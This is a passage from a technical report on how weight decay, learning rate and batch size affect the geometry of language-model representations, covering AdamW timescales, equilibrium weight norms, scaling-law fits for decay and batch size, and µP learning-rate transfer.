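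Changing the learning rate η had only a small, inconsistent effect on the effective rank, while changing the weight decay λ had a consistent one. This suggests that the AdamW timescale does not determine the effective rank, because multiplying either setting by 10 has the same effect on the timescale and so should have changed the rank in the same way.

### A direction shared by every token

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between rows of the unembedding matrix. In one set of runs, it was 0.91 at a width of 64, 0.79 at 384 and 0.66 at 768, and the effective ranks were 49%, 74% and 85% of the maximum. An average similarity of 0.66 is very high for a matrix whose effective rank is 85% of the maximum. A single direction shared by all rows could account for most of the similarity.

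Suppose every row has length 1, and the average cosine similarity is c. If one shared direction causes all the similarity, that direction carries a share c of the total squared strength. Let the other m − 1 directions divide the rest equally. The singular values are then proportional to

√c, once, and √((1 − c)/(m − 1)), m − 1 times

For c = 0.66 and m = 768, the formula for effective rank gives 88% of the maximum. For the two narrower models it gives 79% and 55%. All three values are slightly above the measured ones, so a single shared direction would explain most of the lost rank.

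A shared direction does not have to hurt predictions. The score of token i is ⟨wᵢ, h⟩, where h is the final vector. Adding the same vector c₀ to every row wᵢ adds ⟨c₀, h⟩ to every score, and the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores. The loss therefore does not depend on the shared component, while weight decay shrinks it. That would explain why stronger decay raises the effective rank, and why some models with a very low effective rank still had a good loss.

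Kulkarni and colleagues offer the more general explanation that decay stops any direction from dominating and counteracts very uneven gradient updates. They did not test either account by removing the shared component, but another of their results fits the shared-component account. The 4M models with weak decay predicted well until the researchers rounded the weights to low precision, which sharply raised the loss. Rounding can easily erase small differences between tokens when they are added to a large shared component.

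Across all 108 models, higher effective rank went with lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). Controlling for the training settings reduced the correlation to −0.13, so the settings accounted for most of the association.

### Why wider models reacted less

Batch size changed the effective rank a lot in the narrow models and only marginally in the wider ones. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest this is because halving the effective rank means suppressing 32 dimensions in a model of width 64 but 384 in a model of width 768, and a disturbance that suppresses 32 dimensions is unlikely to suppress 384.

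If the average cosine similarity were 0.91 in both models, the shared-direction calculation would give an effective rank of 55% of the maximum at width 64 and 70% at width 768, because one dominant direction takes up a smaller fraction of a larger space. A wider model can therefore have a higher percentage even if a single direction dominates it just as much, so the percentage alone can't show whether training settings matter less at scale.

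The models also differed in peak learning rate as well as width, with the rate falling from 0.015 in the narrowest to 0.0053 in the widest. Larger models can usually train with larger batches before their loss gets worse. Kulkarni and colleagues present the dimension count as a hypothesis. Their widest model is about a tenth as wide as a large language model, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the widths they tested to apply at that scale.

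### The activations moved less than the matrix

SAEs take activations as input, so a change in the unembedding matrix affects them only if the activations change too. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the final layer's activations at the last token of each text. These activations had a higher effective rank than the matrix, and their effective rank varied much less between training runs and hardly changed with batch size.

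Weight decay was a partial exception. Under strong decay, the effective rank of the activations rose, but their average cosine similarity stayed nearly constant. Ending training at a higher learning rate raised the effective rank of the matrix but lowered that of the activations. Kulkarni and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the matrix and the activations to agree, since output errors shape the matrix directly, while the whole stack of layers produces the activations.

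The sweep did not include measurements of the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs. It is therefore strong evidence about the unembedding matrix but only weak evidence about the features an SAE would extract.

### Linear probes in models of up to 4 billion parameters

A much larger sweep by Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, did include the middle layers. They compared 38 language models from two families, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and weight decay between 0 and 10. They mainly studied how well the models could later learn new tasks, but they also examined the models before that training.

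One test used linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation's values. Han and colleagues trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews and to sort news articles into four topics. In all five groups of models, stronger decay tended to give more accurate probes at every layer, with small reversals between neighbouring decay values.

This is encouraging for reading broad concepts, but sentiment and news topic are among the broadest. Prieto and colleagues propose that weight decay helps explain why language models store related features in clusters. In such a model, a probe could easily identify an article's topic even if the directions for individual words had partly merged. Probe accuracy on two common categories also can't show whether the model kept its rare features.

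The other relevant test concerned attention, the mechanism that determines how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. Attention scores pairs of tokens with a query-key matrix, the product of two smaller trained matrices. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of this matrix, while the default of 0.1 left it nearly full rank. Stronger decay had the opposite effect on the unembedding matrix in the models of Kulkarni and colleagues, where it raised the effective rank.

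The two results are compatible because weight decay acts differently on a product of matrices than on a single matrix. For a single matrix, it resembles a penalty on the sum of the squared singular values, σ₁² + σ₂² + …. Earlier theoretical work, which Han and colleagues build on, shows that when two matrices are multiplied and each has its own decay, the smallest possible penalty for a given product is proportional to the plain sum, σ₁ + σ₂ + …. Under the squared penalty, lowering a singular value from 0.1 to 0 reduces the penalty by only 0.01, while lowering one from 1 to 0.9 reduces it by 0.19. Under the plain sum, both changes reduce it by 0.1. Decay can therefore remove weak directions from a product entirely, whereas on a single matrix it mainly shrinks the strongest ones.

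The decay values in the two studies are also not directly comparable. At λ = 0.01, the weights of Kulkarni and colleagues' 75M model had a memory of about 19,000 steps, or 15% of the run. In Han and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the default λ = 0.1 gave a memory of about 67,000 steps, longer than the 38,000-step run. The memory fell to 17% of the run only at λ = 1. (All these figures use the peak learning rate.) Relative to run length, the weakest decay in Kulkarni and colleagues' study was about as strong as the strongest decay Han and colleagues used at 4 billion parameters.

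### What the different measures say about weak decay

Put side by side, the results for weak decay look contradictory:

| What was measured | Networks | With weaker decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of features with a long enough vector | Toy autoencoders of Liu and colleagues | Rises |
| Variety of SAE latents in use | Traffic-sign classifiers in *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* | Collapses below about 0.01 |
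| Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Language models of Kulkarni and colleagues | Falls |
| Accuracy of linear probes | Language models of Han and colleagues | Tends to fall |
| Rank of the query-key matrix | Language models of Han and colleagues | Rises |

These results can all be true, even of one network. In the shared-direction example, every token's row has length 1, so the network has stored every token by Liu and colleagues' measure. But at a width of 64, its effective rank is only about half the maximum. Both can hold because storage depends on the length of each vector, while effective rank depends on how the vectors' combined strength is spread over the directions.

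How many of its latents an SAE uses depends on the activations and on how often features occur. If weak weight decay let a few high-variance directions take up the SAE's capacity, the SAE could use the same few latents for almost every input, even though many other features were still present along lower-variance directions. An SAE's use of only a few latents therefore doesn't prove that the network has few features.

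Nobody has checked whether this happened in the traffic-sign models. One could find out by measuring the variance of their activations along each direction, removing the strongest directions, and training the SAEs again. If varied latents then appeared below the threshold as well, the features were already there. Otherwise, the networks had probably learned fewer features or stored them in a form the SAE can't separate.

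The experiments also cover different ranges of decay. The toy networks lost features when decay was strong, while SAEs had problems with the traffic-sign classifiers when decay was close to zero. A moderate amount could avoid both problems. In Han and colleagues' Llama-2 models, another attention matrix kept its rank up to a decay of 1.0, but above that both its rank and the models' performance collapsed.

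The task might affect the result as much as the weight decay does. A traffic-sign classifier only has to distinguish a fixed set of signs, so it can discard everything else about the image. In classifiers, weight decay encourages neural collapse, in which all activations for one class contract towards a single point; Han and colleagues cite a proof of this for wide networks. An SAE could then assign a latent to each class and score well on monosemanticity, even though the network had discarded most other features. A language model has to predict tens of thousands of different tokens in varied contexts, so it can't simplify its activations to the same degree. I think the traffic-sign result is a good reason to run the same test on language models, but we can't predict the outcome well from it.

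### How far in size the evidence reaches

There seems to be no published sweep that trains SAEs on language models differing only in weight decay, learning rate or batch size. The nearest experiment, in the LessWrong post *sae regularization produces more interpretable models*, compares SAEs on language models with 4 layers and a width of 64, but these models differ by an extra SAE term in the training loss.

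A proper sweep would need repeated runs, because SAEs vary even when the language model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in more than one SAE. If SAEs from models trained with weak and strong weight decay also shared 30% of their features, that overlap would not be evidence that weight decay had an effect. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty did, so the number of repeats needed would depend on the type of SAE.

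So far, the only SAE evidence from a sweep of ordinary training settings comes from image classifiers with about 6 million parameters. In language models, tests of how batch size and learning rate affect geometry have used models with at most 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Tests of weight decay have used models with up to 4 billion parameters, but at that size Han and colleagues had only three models, with decay values of 0, 0.1 and 1.0, and they used probes instead of SAEs.

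## How weight decay, learning rate and batch size are scaled together

The experiments so far used weight decay values (λ) from 0 to 10. These values are hard to compare because the effect of a given λ depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps, and which matrix the weights belong to, all of which change as models and datasets grow.

### Weights as a moving average

Write u for AdamW's normalised gradient, ĝ/(√v̂ + ε), so that one step is w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu. Applying this over and over, and ignoring what is left of the initial weights, gives

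w = −η [u₀ + (1 − ηλ)u₁ + (1 − ηλ)²u₂ + …]

where u₀ is the latest update, u₁ the one before it, and so on. An update that is 1/(ηλ) steps old counts about 37% as much as the newest, and one three times as old counts 5%. That is why 1/(ηλ) is a sensible measure of the weights' memory. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1 it covers 13% of a run of 250,000 steps.

A learning rate η of 0.003 with a weight decay λ of 0.01 gives the same memory of past updates as a rate of 0.0003 with a decay of 0.1, because the product ηλ is the same. Wang and Aitchison proved that if multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change a network's output, two runs with the same ηλ at every step compute the same function throughout training, provided their initial weights and ε are scaled to match. The runs differ only in the size of their weights, which are ten times larger at the higher learning rate.

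In practice the learning rate falls during training, which lengthens the memory towards the end. Suppose it falls in a straight line to zero, and let τ be the memory at the peak learning rate as a share of the run. An update made a fraction x of the run before the end then contributes to the final weights in proportion to

x · exp(−x²/(2τ))

which is largest at x = √τ. For τ = 0.13 that is about 36% of the run before the end. The last updates count for little because the learning rate is almost zero when they arrive. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, point out that two runs with the same schedule shape and the same τ weigh their training data in the same way, even if they use different batch sizes. They also acknowledge a limit of the moving-average view, which is that each update depends on the weights at the time and so isn't an independent input.

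### How long the weight vectors get

Random updates would make a weight vector longer and longer. Decay removes a fixed fraction of its length at each step, so it takes more from a long vector than from a short one, and at some length the two effects balance. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out where. Squaring the update rule gives

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² − 2η(1 − ηλ)⟨w, u⟩ + η²‖u‖²

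If the updates are uncorrelated with the weights, the middle term averages zero. At equilibrium the average squared length no longer changes, so

(2ηλ − η²λ²)‖w‖² = η²‖u‖²

Since ηλ is tiny, the second term in the bracket is negligible, which leaves

‖w‖² ≈ (η/2λ)‖u‖²  and  η‖u‖/‖w‖ ≈ √(2ηλ)

The left-hand formula gives the length of the weights, and the right-hand formula gives the size of one update relative to that length. The entries of u are typically around 1 in AdamW, so a single weight settles near √(η/2λ), which is 0.039 in the example. Each step changes the weight vector by about 0.8% of its length.

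AdamW also uses momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps. With the usual momentum of 0.9, each step is shorter, but successive steps point in similar directions, so the equilibrium length is the same. The relative change per step falls to about 0.18%, a turn of a tenth of a degree.

The gap between the squared length and its equilibrium value shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of 1/(2ηλ) steps, about 16,700 in the example. For the 4-billion-parameter model that Han and colleagues trained with the default decay, 1/(ηλ) was larger than the number of steps in the whole run. Even if the learning rate had stayed at its peak, about a third of the initial gap would have remained at the end, so the formula shouldn't be applied to such a run.

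### When the updates are not random

The derivation treats training as a random walk in which noise dominates the gradient. But a network learns from the part of the gradient that stays consistent. If an entry of u has a steady average μ, with noise of size about 1 around it, the weight settles around −μ/λ and fluctuates by about √(η/2λ). The steady part is larger than the fluctuations when

|μ| > √(ηλ/2)

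which is only 0.4% of a typical update in the example. This is a crude calculation, because the gradient changes once the weight has grown. It does suggest one way for the settings to matter to features: the longer the memory, the weaker a consistent signal can be and still stand out from the noise. Features that are rare or only slightly useful would plausibly give such weak signals.

Momentum also breaks the assumption, because the weights contain recent updates and the next update resembles those updates. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, tested the geometric version of the argument, in which weight norms grow because of steps perpendicular to the weights. Chou trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet and cancelled the growth from those steps. The weight norms hardly changed, and accuracy went from 77.45% to 77.15%.

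Chou takes this as evidence against the geometric argument, but momentum could explain the result. In Kosson and colleagues' formulas, with a momentum of 0.9, only about 5% of the growth in squared length comes from the current step's own squared length. The rest comes from its overlap with earlier steps, so removing the perpendicular part should change little. Chou's derivation also makes the squared length proportional to η/λ, and it assumes only that updates eventually become independent of those far in the past. That proportionality is probably safer to rely on than the exact constant.

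### Two jobs for one setting

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size. If a matrix feeds straight into one, doubling the matrix doubles its output and the normalisation layer undoes the change. Shrinking such a matrix through weight decay therefore doesn't make it simpler, but it does speed up learning, because the same step turns a short vector further than a long one. *MuonGS* (2026) gives the effective learning rate under Adam in this situation as proportional to η/‖W‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the length of the weights. At equilibrium this is proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay, so raising λ fourfold at the same η halves ‖W‖ and doubles the effective learning rate.

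Kosson and colleagues tested this explanation by building optimizers that directly set the angle by which each update turns the weights. These optimizers provided the benefits of weight decay without relying on decay to bring the weights to the right length. At equilibrium, AdamW also turns the weights of different layers and neurons at about the same rate, regardless of gradient size, and the experiments suggest that this balance helps training.

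The length of the rows in the unembedding matrix does matter, because no normalisation follows it and longer rows make the predictions more confident. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the model gives one about 7.4 times the probability of the other. Doubling both rows raises the difference to 4 and the ratio to about 55. Weight decay directly opposes this growth. Length usually matters in the embedding matrix too. This matrix turns each input token into the first vector of the residual stream, and the vector's length determines how much the token itself contributes compared with what later layers add. An exception is Inkling, an open model from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. As Raschka describes, it normalises the vector right after the embedding lookup, so the length of an embedding makes no difference.

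Most other matrices fall somewhere in between. Chou notes that in the widely used Llama 3 design, most layers are not immediately followed by normalisation. If the embeddings and the output of every layer that writes to the residual stream doubled, the next normalisation would cancel the change, but if only one layer's output doubled, that layer's share of the stream would rise. Weight decay on these matrices therefore affects both the speed of learning and how much a layer contributes to the stream relative to the others.

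### Translating a toy model's λ

The toy autoencoders of Liu and colleagues have no normalisation, so a feature with a shorter vector has a weaker readout. The closest counterpart in a language model is the unembedding matrix. The toy result is less directly relevant to an SAE on a middle layer, because its input activations come from matrices where weight decay partly sets the effective learning rate.

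Even where weight decay plays the same role in two runs, there is no single way to convert its coefficient λ from one to the other. Suppose a toy run uses η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, and a language model uses η = 0.0003. Matching the toy run's memory of 1,000 steps would require λ = 3.3 in the language model, while matching its ratio η/λ, and so its equilibrium weight size, would require λ = 0.003. Both conversions are reasonable, yet they differ by a factor of 1,100. The same ambiguity affects the threshold near 0.01 in *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*.

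### From a constant timescale to a power law

Wang and Aitchison proposed in 2024 that the best AdamW timescale, τ = B/(ηλD), stays about the same as models and datasets grow, so the best λ is proportional to 1/D when B and η are fixed. They trained two kinds of image classifier on subsets of ImageNet, from 80,000 images to the full 1.28 million, for 100 passes each. The best λ fell steeply as the dataset grew, while the best timescale hardly changed. A language model with 124 million parameters showed the same pattern when trained on a quarter, a half and all of a text collection, with about four passes over the data.

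Other researchers keep ηλ the same across model sizes, which keeps the memory at a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed share of the run. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that the two rules conflict, because larger models usually train for more steps. Short experiments can't show which rule is better. In that paper's 2,000-step runs, weight decay had no significant benefit. At ηλ = 0.00003, for instance, 2,000 steps of decay shrink the weights by only 6%.

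Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras ran a much larger test on language models that make one pass over their data. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, using µP and a learning rate that fell linearly to zero.

They found that the best timescale stays constant when only the batch size changes. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so λ has to double for the timescale to cover the same share of the data. For a model with 610 million parameters, the best timescale was stable for batches from about 130,000 to 4 million tokens. Raising η instead worked less well, because training became unstable above a certain learning rate. Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning η at six of eight batch sizes. The advantage was 0.02 to 0.03 for the two largest batches. Below 4 million tokens it was at most 0.005,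 which is not much more than the variation of up to 0.003 between repeated runs of a smaller model.

When the amount of data per parameter changes, the best timescale changes too:

τ_best = 1.084 (D/N)^(−0.527)

where N is the number of parameters. (Elsewhere the paper gives the exponent as −0.520.) At 20 tokens per parameter the memory should cover 22% of the run, and at 1,280 only 2.5%. Four runs left out of the fit, including one with 3.3 billion parameters, agreed with it.

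Multiplying τ by D gives the memory in tokens, 1.084 N^0.527 D^0.473. This is close to √(ND), the geometric mean of the parameter and token counts, which is easier to remember. If the data quadruples and nothing else changes, the older rule of a constant timescale requires dividing λ by 4, while the power law requires dividing it by only 1.9.

### The best batch size

Bergsma and colleagues also fitted the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a given model and dataset:

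B_best = 0.0306 D^0.383, in sequences of 2,048 tokens

Training with larger batches finishes sooner but needs more data to reach the same loss. If D_min is the least data that can reach a given loss, training with batch size B needs D_min(1 + B/B_crit), where B_crit is the critical batch size, at which the run needs twice the minimum. One fit gives B_crit = 0.0471 D_min^0.462 sequences. Neither formula contains the model size, so on this account larger models use larger batches because they train on more data.

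Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reached the same conclusion about model size by fitting the loss with separate terms for parameters, batch size and number of steps. He compared the resulting law with that of Bergsma and colleagues, with one called Step-Law, and with an earlier one from the AI company DeepSeek. The fits diverge when extended to long runs:

| Fit | Exponent of D | Best batch for 100 billion tokens | Best batch for 10 trillion tokens |
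| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 0.383 | 1.0 million tokens | 6.0 million tokens |
| Step-Law | 0.571 | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| Schaipp | 0.566 | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| DeepSeek | 0.688 | 3.2 million | 76 million |

Schaipp and Step-Law used the same training runs, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The disagreement may also matter less than it seems to, because in the 610-million-parameter model of Bergsma and colleagues, batches of 126, 252 and 504 sequences all reached a loss between 2.563 and 2.570 once λ was tuned.

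### A long run worked out

Consider a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens, which is 100 tokens per parameter. The power law gives τ = 0.096, so the memory should be about 960 billion tokens. With a batch of 16 million tokens the run takes 625,000 steps and the memory is 60,000 steps. If the learning rate is 0.0001, then

λ = 1/(0.0001 × 60,000) ≈ 0.17

With a batch of 6 million tokens, the same calculation gives a best λ of 0.063. The common default of 0.1 is right for a batch of about 9.6 million tokens. At the 16-million-token batch, training on 30 trillion tokens instead lowers the best λ from 0.17 to 0.10.

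The two batch sizes have the same timescale, but by the equilibrium formula a typical weight would be 0.017 at the larger batch and 0.028 at the smaller one. Keeping the timescale at its best value therefore doesn't keep the pressure on the length of feature vectors constant. The toy experiments were about this pressure in the unembedding matrix.

This model is 30 times larger than any that Bergsma and colleagues trained, and their widest models had a width of only 2,048. They also used only one dataset and one learning-rate schedule. Many large models are also mixtures of experts (MoE), which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The power law gives timescales that differ by a factor of five depending on whether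 N counts total or active parameters, and Bergsma and colleagues did not include any MoE models in their fit.

The learning rate may have to change as well. Bergsma and colleagues set it with µP and adjusted only λ, but in other experiments the best learning rate fell as training got longer. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) combines one such result, η proportional to D^(−0.32), with the timescale law. λ then falls only as D^(−0.16) at a fixed model and batch size, although the paper doesn't establish that this combination is optimal.

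Two laboratories could follow the same timescale law and have their weight norms move in opposite directions, depending on which recipe they use. With ten times the data, both recipes cut ηλ to about a third. Lowering λ alone makes the equilibrium weights about 1.7 times larger, whereas splitting the cut between η and λ, as in the combined rule, makes them 17% smaller.

The best learning rate also depends on whether the extra data comes from more steps or larger batches. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), it fell when the number of steps grew at a fixed batch size. It stayed almost the same when the batch size grew instead, with the other settings adjusted by the paper's rules.

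### Decay that follows the learning rate

With ordinary AdamW, λ stays constant while η falls, so the equilibrium length, proportional to √(η/λ), falls too. If the learning rate ends at a tenth of its peak, the target length drops to 32% of what it was. For a matrix that feeds into normalisation, the gradient also grows as the weights shrink. Defazio proposed this in 2025 as the reason gradient norms often rise late in training, and suggested multiplying the decay by η/η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate. The fraction removed per step becomes

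λη²/η_max

and the equilibrium length stays constant, since η cancels out. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), this version, AdamC, kept gradient and weight norms stable in runs of 200 billion tokens and ended at a lower loss than AdamW.

The change is another reason to distrust values of λ reported without their update rule. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) uses the same rule without dividing by η_max, so typical values of λ are 5 to 50. A decay of 0.1 with a peak learning rate of 0.0048 becomes 21 in that convention and has the same effect.

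Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, tested the rule with Muon, an optimizer that gives every singular direction of a matrix update about the same size. He trained MoE models with 73 to 932 million parameters, each once with constant decay and once with scaled decay. Scaled decay reached the same loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps. In the largest model, the typical weight fell by about 60% from its peak under constant decay but stayed nearly flat under scaled decay. By the end of training, the typical weights in the two runs differed by a factor of 5.4.

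In matrices whose norm doesn't affect the output, this means the same nominal step was 5.4 times larger relative to the weights under constant decay. So scaled decay lets the effective learning rate fall with the schedule, while constant decay partly cancels that fall. Apte emphasises another explanation, that constant decay keeps pulling the weights away from the minimum of the loss.

The equilibrium formula also failed in two ways in the experiment. The updates tended to point outwards along the existing weights, so the middle term of the derivation was not zero, and Apte had to add it back to predict the norms. In about the last fifth of training, even the corrected formula failed because the learning rate changed faster than the weights could adjust.

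Apte used λ = 0.1 for both versions. Scaled decay applies roughly a quarter less decay in total over his schedule, so some of the gain might come from the smaller amount rather than the timing. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) shows that timing matters in its own right, at least with Muon, by comparing temporary decay with several constant values. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, decay for only the first 44% of training gave a final loss 0.026 lower than the best constant value tested and 0.028 lower than no decay. The whole advantage appeared after the decay had stopped. Early decay schedules also helped at 3.4 billion parameters.

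Some very large models already use decay of this kind. Reflection AI trained Beam with AdamC, and Raschka reports that Inkling's decay is coupled to the square of the learning rate. Whether the rule covers the unembedding matrix is important for the geometry of features. Defazio left the output layer out of the correction, Apte trained it with no decay, and Reflection AI applied the correction to every parameter that has decay. If decay shrinks the direction shared by all tokens in that matrix, as the results of Kulkarni and colleagues suggest, these choices should lead to visibly different effective ranks. They found that the effective rank was highest when training ended at 10% of the peak learning rate, which fits this explanation because decay was still acting at the end. No published work seems to compare SAEs or feature overlap between constant and scheduled decay.

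### What drifts with scale

The table below uses the fits of Bergsma and colleagues to estimate how the settings change with scale, assuming the batch size with the lowest loss. In the right-hand column, width and depth grow in proportion, so a model with ten times the parameters is 2.15 times as wide, and µP divides the learning rate by the same factor.

| Quantity | 10 times the data, same model | 10 times the data and parameters |
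| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size | × 2.4 | × 2.4 |
| Training steps | × 4.1 | × 4.1 |
| Best timescale (share of run) | × 0.30 | unchanged |
| Memory in tokens | × 3.0 | × 10 |
| Memory in steps | × 1.2 | × 4.1 |
| Best λ | × 0.81 | × 0.52 |
| Typical weight, √(η/2λ) | × 1.11 | × 0.94 |
| Relative update per step, √(2ηλ) | × 0.90 | × 0.49 |

Only the timescale stays fixed, and only if data and parameters grow together. The best weight decay λ changes slowly, which may be why 0.1 has remained a default even as models and datasets have grown so much. The size of a typical weight barely changes. The amount of text that each weight averages over grows the most.

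This could count as stronger or weaker decay, depending on the measure. When a model trains on far more tokens per parameter, its memory covers a smaller share of the run, so decay is stronger by that measure. But λ and ηλ both fall in both columns, and by the rough signal-to-noise estimate above, a lower ηλ should help weak features survive. For the unembedding matrix, the sweep by Kulkarni and colleagues suggests that λ is the better guide. To find out which measure is better for the middle layers, one could train models with the same timescale but different ratios of η to λ and compare their SAEs.

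## Rules for keeping learning rates valid as models get wider and deeper

Laboratories can't afford to try several learning rates on their largest models, so engineers tune the learning rate on a small proxy model and use a rule to convert it for the large one. The best-known rule is µP, which we already used in the previous section's estimates to lower the learning rate as width increases. It is designed to keep activations changing by the same amount per step at every width. Recent experiments suggest that it does so only early in training, and that weight decay does so afterwards.

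### What width does to an update

A weight matrix W in a network turns an activation x, whose m entries are each about 1 in size, into y = Wx, so each entry of y is a sum of m products. Standard parametrization draws the initial weights at random with a typical size of 1/√m, so each product is also about 1/√m in size. The products have random signs and partly cancel, which makes their sum only about √m times as large as a single product. The entries of y therefore start at about 1 in size at any width.

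The updates add up instead of cancelling. For a single training example, the gradient for each row of W is a multiple of x. AdamW then changes every weight by about η, with signs that match x, so on that input the m changes all push each entry of y in the same direction and move it by about ηm. With η = 0.001, each entry moves by about 0.5 at a width of 512 and about 8 at a width of 8,192, where the change would be much larger than the original activation. Under standard parametrization, one learning rate applies to all weights, and engineers have to find a lower one each time the model gets wider.

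µP removes the dependence on m by treating two kinds of weights differently:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrices whose inputs and outputs both grow with width | proportional to 1/m | proportional to 1/m |
| Embeddings and other weights with only one growing dimension | constant | constant |

An embedding needs no correction because the model looks up a single row of the matrix instead of summing over m terms. µP also divides the token scores by m, and the attention scores by the head size instead of its square root. Both scores are dot products of vectors that training tends to align, so they grow with the number of entries rather than its square root.

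Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derived these rules from the requirement that the largest singular value of each matrix, and of each update, should scale as √(number of outputs/number of inputs). For a square matrix, it should therefore stay constant as width grows. A random matrix with entries of size 1/√m has a largest singular value of about 2 at any width. The aligned update above has a largest singular value of ηm, which stays constant if η is proportional to 1/m.

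### Learned features and leftover random ones

A very wide network can improve its predictions while its features hardly change. Suppose the output is (1/√m) Σ aᵢhᵢ, where the hᵢ are m hidden activations of size about 1 and each aᵢ is fixed at +1 or −1. To raise the output by 1, training only has to move each hᵢ by 1/√m in the direction of aᵢ. At a width of 10,000, that is about 1% of its size. These small movements add up at the output, but the hidden layer stays almost as random as it was at the start. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime. An SAE trained on such a layer would mostly find directions set by the initial random weights.

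With a factor of 1/m at the output, as in µP, the same change requires every hᵢ to move by about 1, so the hidden layer has to learn at any width.

That is a precondition for interpretable features, but it doesn't determine how a network arranges them. The beginning of this report described three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If training rotates all three by 30 degrees, the activation for each feature moves by 0.52 and every overlap remains −1/2. If it rotates only the first direction by 30 degrees towards the second, that feature's activation also moves by 0.52, but its overlaps become 0 and −0.87. µP controls the size of the movement, which is the same for the first feature in both cases, but not the overlaps, the number of features the network stores or the number active at once. The smallest possible overlap still falls as a model with a fixed number of features gets wider,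 even if its activations change at the same rate.

### Alignment doesn't last

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested whether µP's reasoning holds throughout training. They trained Llama-style language models with 20 layers and widths from 128 to 2,048. The largest model had 1 billion parameters. Each run used 21 billion tokens, over 20,000 AdamW steps with batches of about a million tokens. They applied µP's learning rates to an otherwise standard parametrization because earlier work had found that the rest of µP wasn't needed for transfer. Kosson also led the earlier work on equilibrium weight norms.

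Their analysis rests on the identity

‖Δy‖/‖y‖ = (α_update/α_weights) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

The left side is the relative change in the layer's output, and the last factor is the relative change in its weights. The alignment α of a matrix is ‖Wx‖/(‖W‖‖x‖), which is between 0 and 1 and is high when the rows point along the inputs. µP assumes that α_update doesn't depend on width and that α_weights is about 1/√m, as it is for random weights. The ratio α_update/α_weights then grows as √m, so the relative weight change has to shrink as 1/√m to compensate.

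In the trained models the ratio behaved like this only briefly. It soon fell to about 1 at every width, after which the relative weight change should be the same in narrow and wide models. Whether it is depends on the weight decay λ, because at equilibrium the relative change per step is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. If a model becomes 16 times wider and η falls by a factor of 16 while λ stays the same, the wide model's weights change a quarter as fast late in training. Raising λ by a factor of 16 keeps the rate the same. Engineers call this adjustment independent weight decay, since the decay per step no longer depends on the learning rate.

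The best learning rate transferred well across widths with independent weight decay and poorly with a constant λ. Runs without weight decay fell in between. In the layer Kosson and colleagues plotted, independent decay also kept the relative change of the output nearly equal across widths. ResNet image classifiers gave broadly similar results, although their best learning rate still drifted.

One reason for the failure is that each update averages over a batch of B tokens. The change in y for one token therefore includes a contribution from that token and a smaller one from each of the B − 1 others. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated, the others' combined contribution is larger than the token's own by a factor of about √(B/m), where m is the number of inputs to the layer. In these experiments B was at least 170 times m for every layer, which makes the factor 13 or more. Early in training,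 different tokens have similar gradients, which keeps the alignment high even with a large batch. As the gradients become less similar, α_update comes to depend on width. Meanwhile, the weights become a sum of past updates, so their alignment approaches that of the updates.

µP's assumptions would be right for an infinitely wide network with a finite batch, but larger models don't seem to be getting closer to that limit. In the previous section's estimates, the best batch size grew slightly faster than the width when parameters and data grew together.

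On this account, µP mainly acts as an extended warmup. With a smaller learning rate η and a larger weight decay λ, the first updates are small relative to the initial weights, and the relative updates grow as decay shrinks the weights to their equilibrium size. Kosson and colleagues reproduced most of the benefit without µP by starting from a low learning rate and raising it exponentially. A linear warmup over half the run didn't reproduce this benefit. The exponential warmup needed tuning and was somewhat less stable at high learning rates.

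Equal relative change is only a rule of thumb for choosing learning rates. The result means that a wide model trained with µP and a constant λ may change its representations more slowly late in training than its small proxy did. Comparing SAEs across widths would then mix the effect of width with the effect of slower learning.

### Scaling weight decay with the square root of width

Fan and colleagues instead held constant the gain of a layer, which is the typical size of its output entries divided by that of its input entries. They trained Llama-style models with widths from 256 to 2,048, about 19 to 500 million parameters, for 20,000 steps each.

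At a fixed width, the learning rate and the weight decay changed the scale of a matrix's singular values but hardly their relative sizes. Doubling λ divided all of them by about √2, and doubling both η and λ left them as they were. Across widths, the largest singular values followed

σ_max ∝ √(η/λ) · m^0.75

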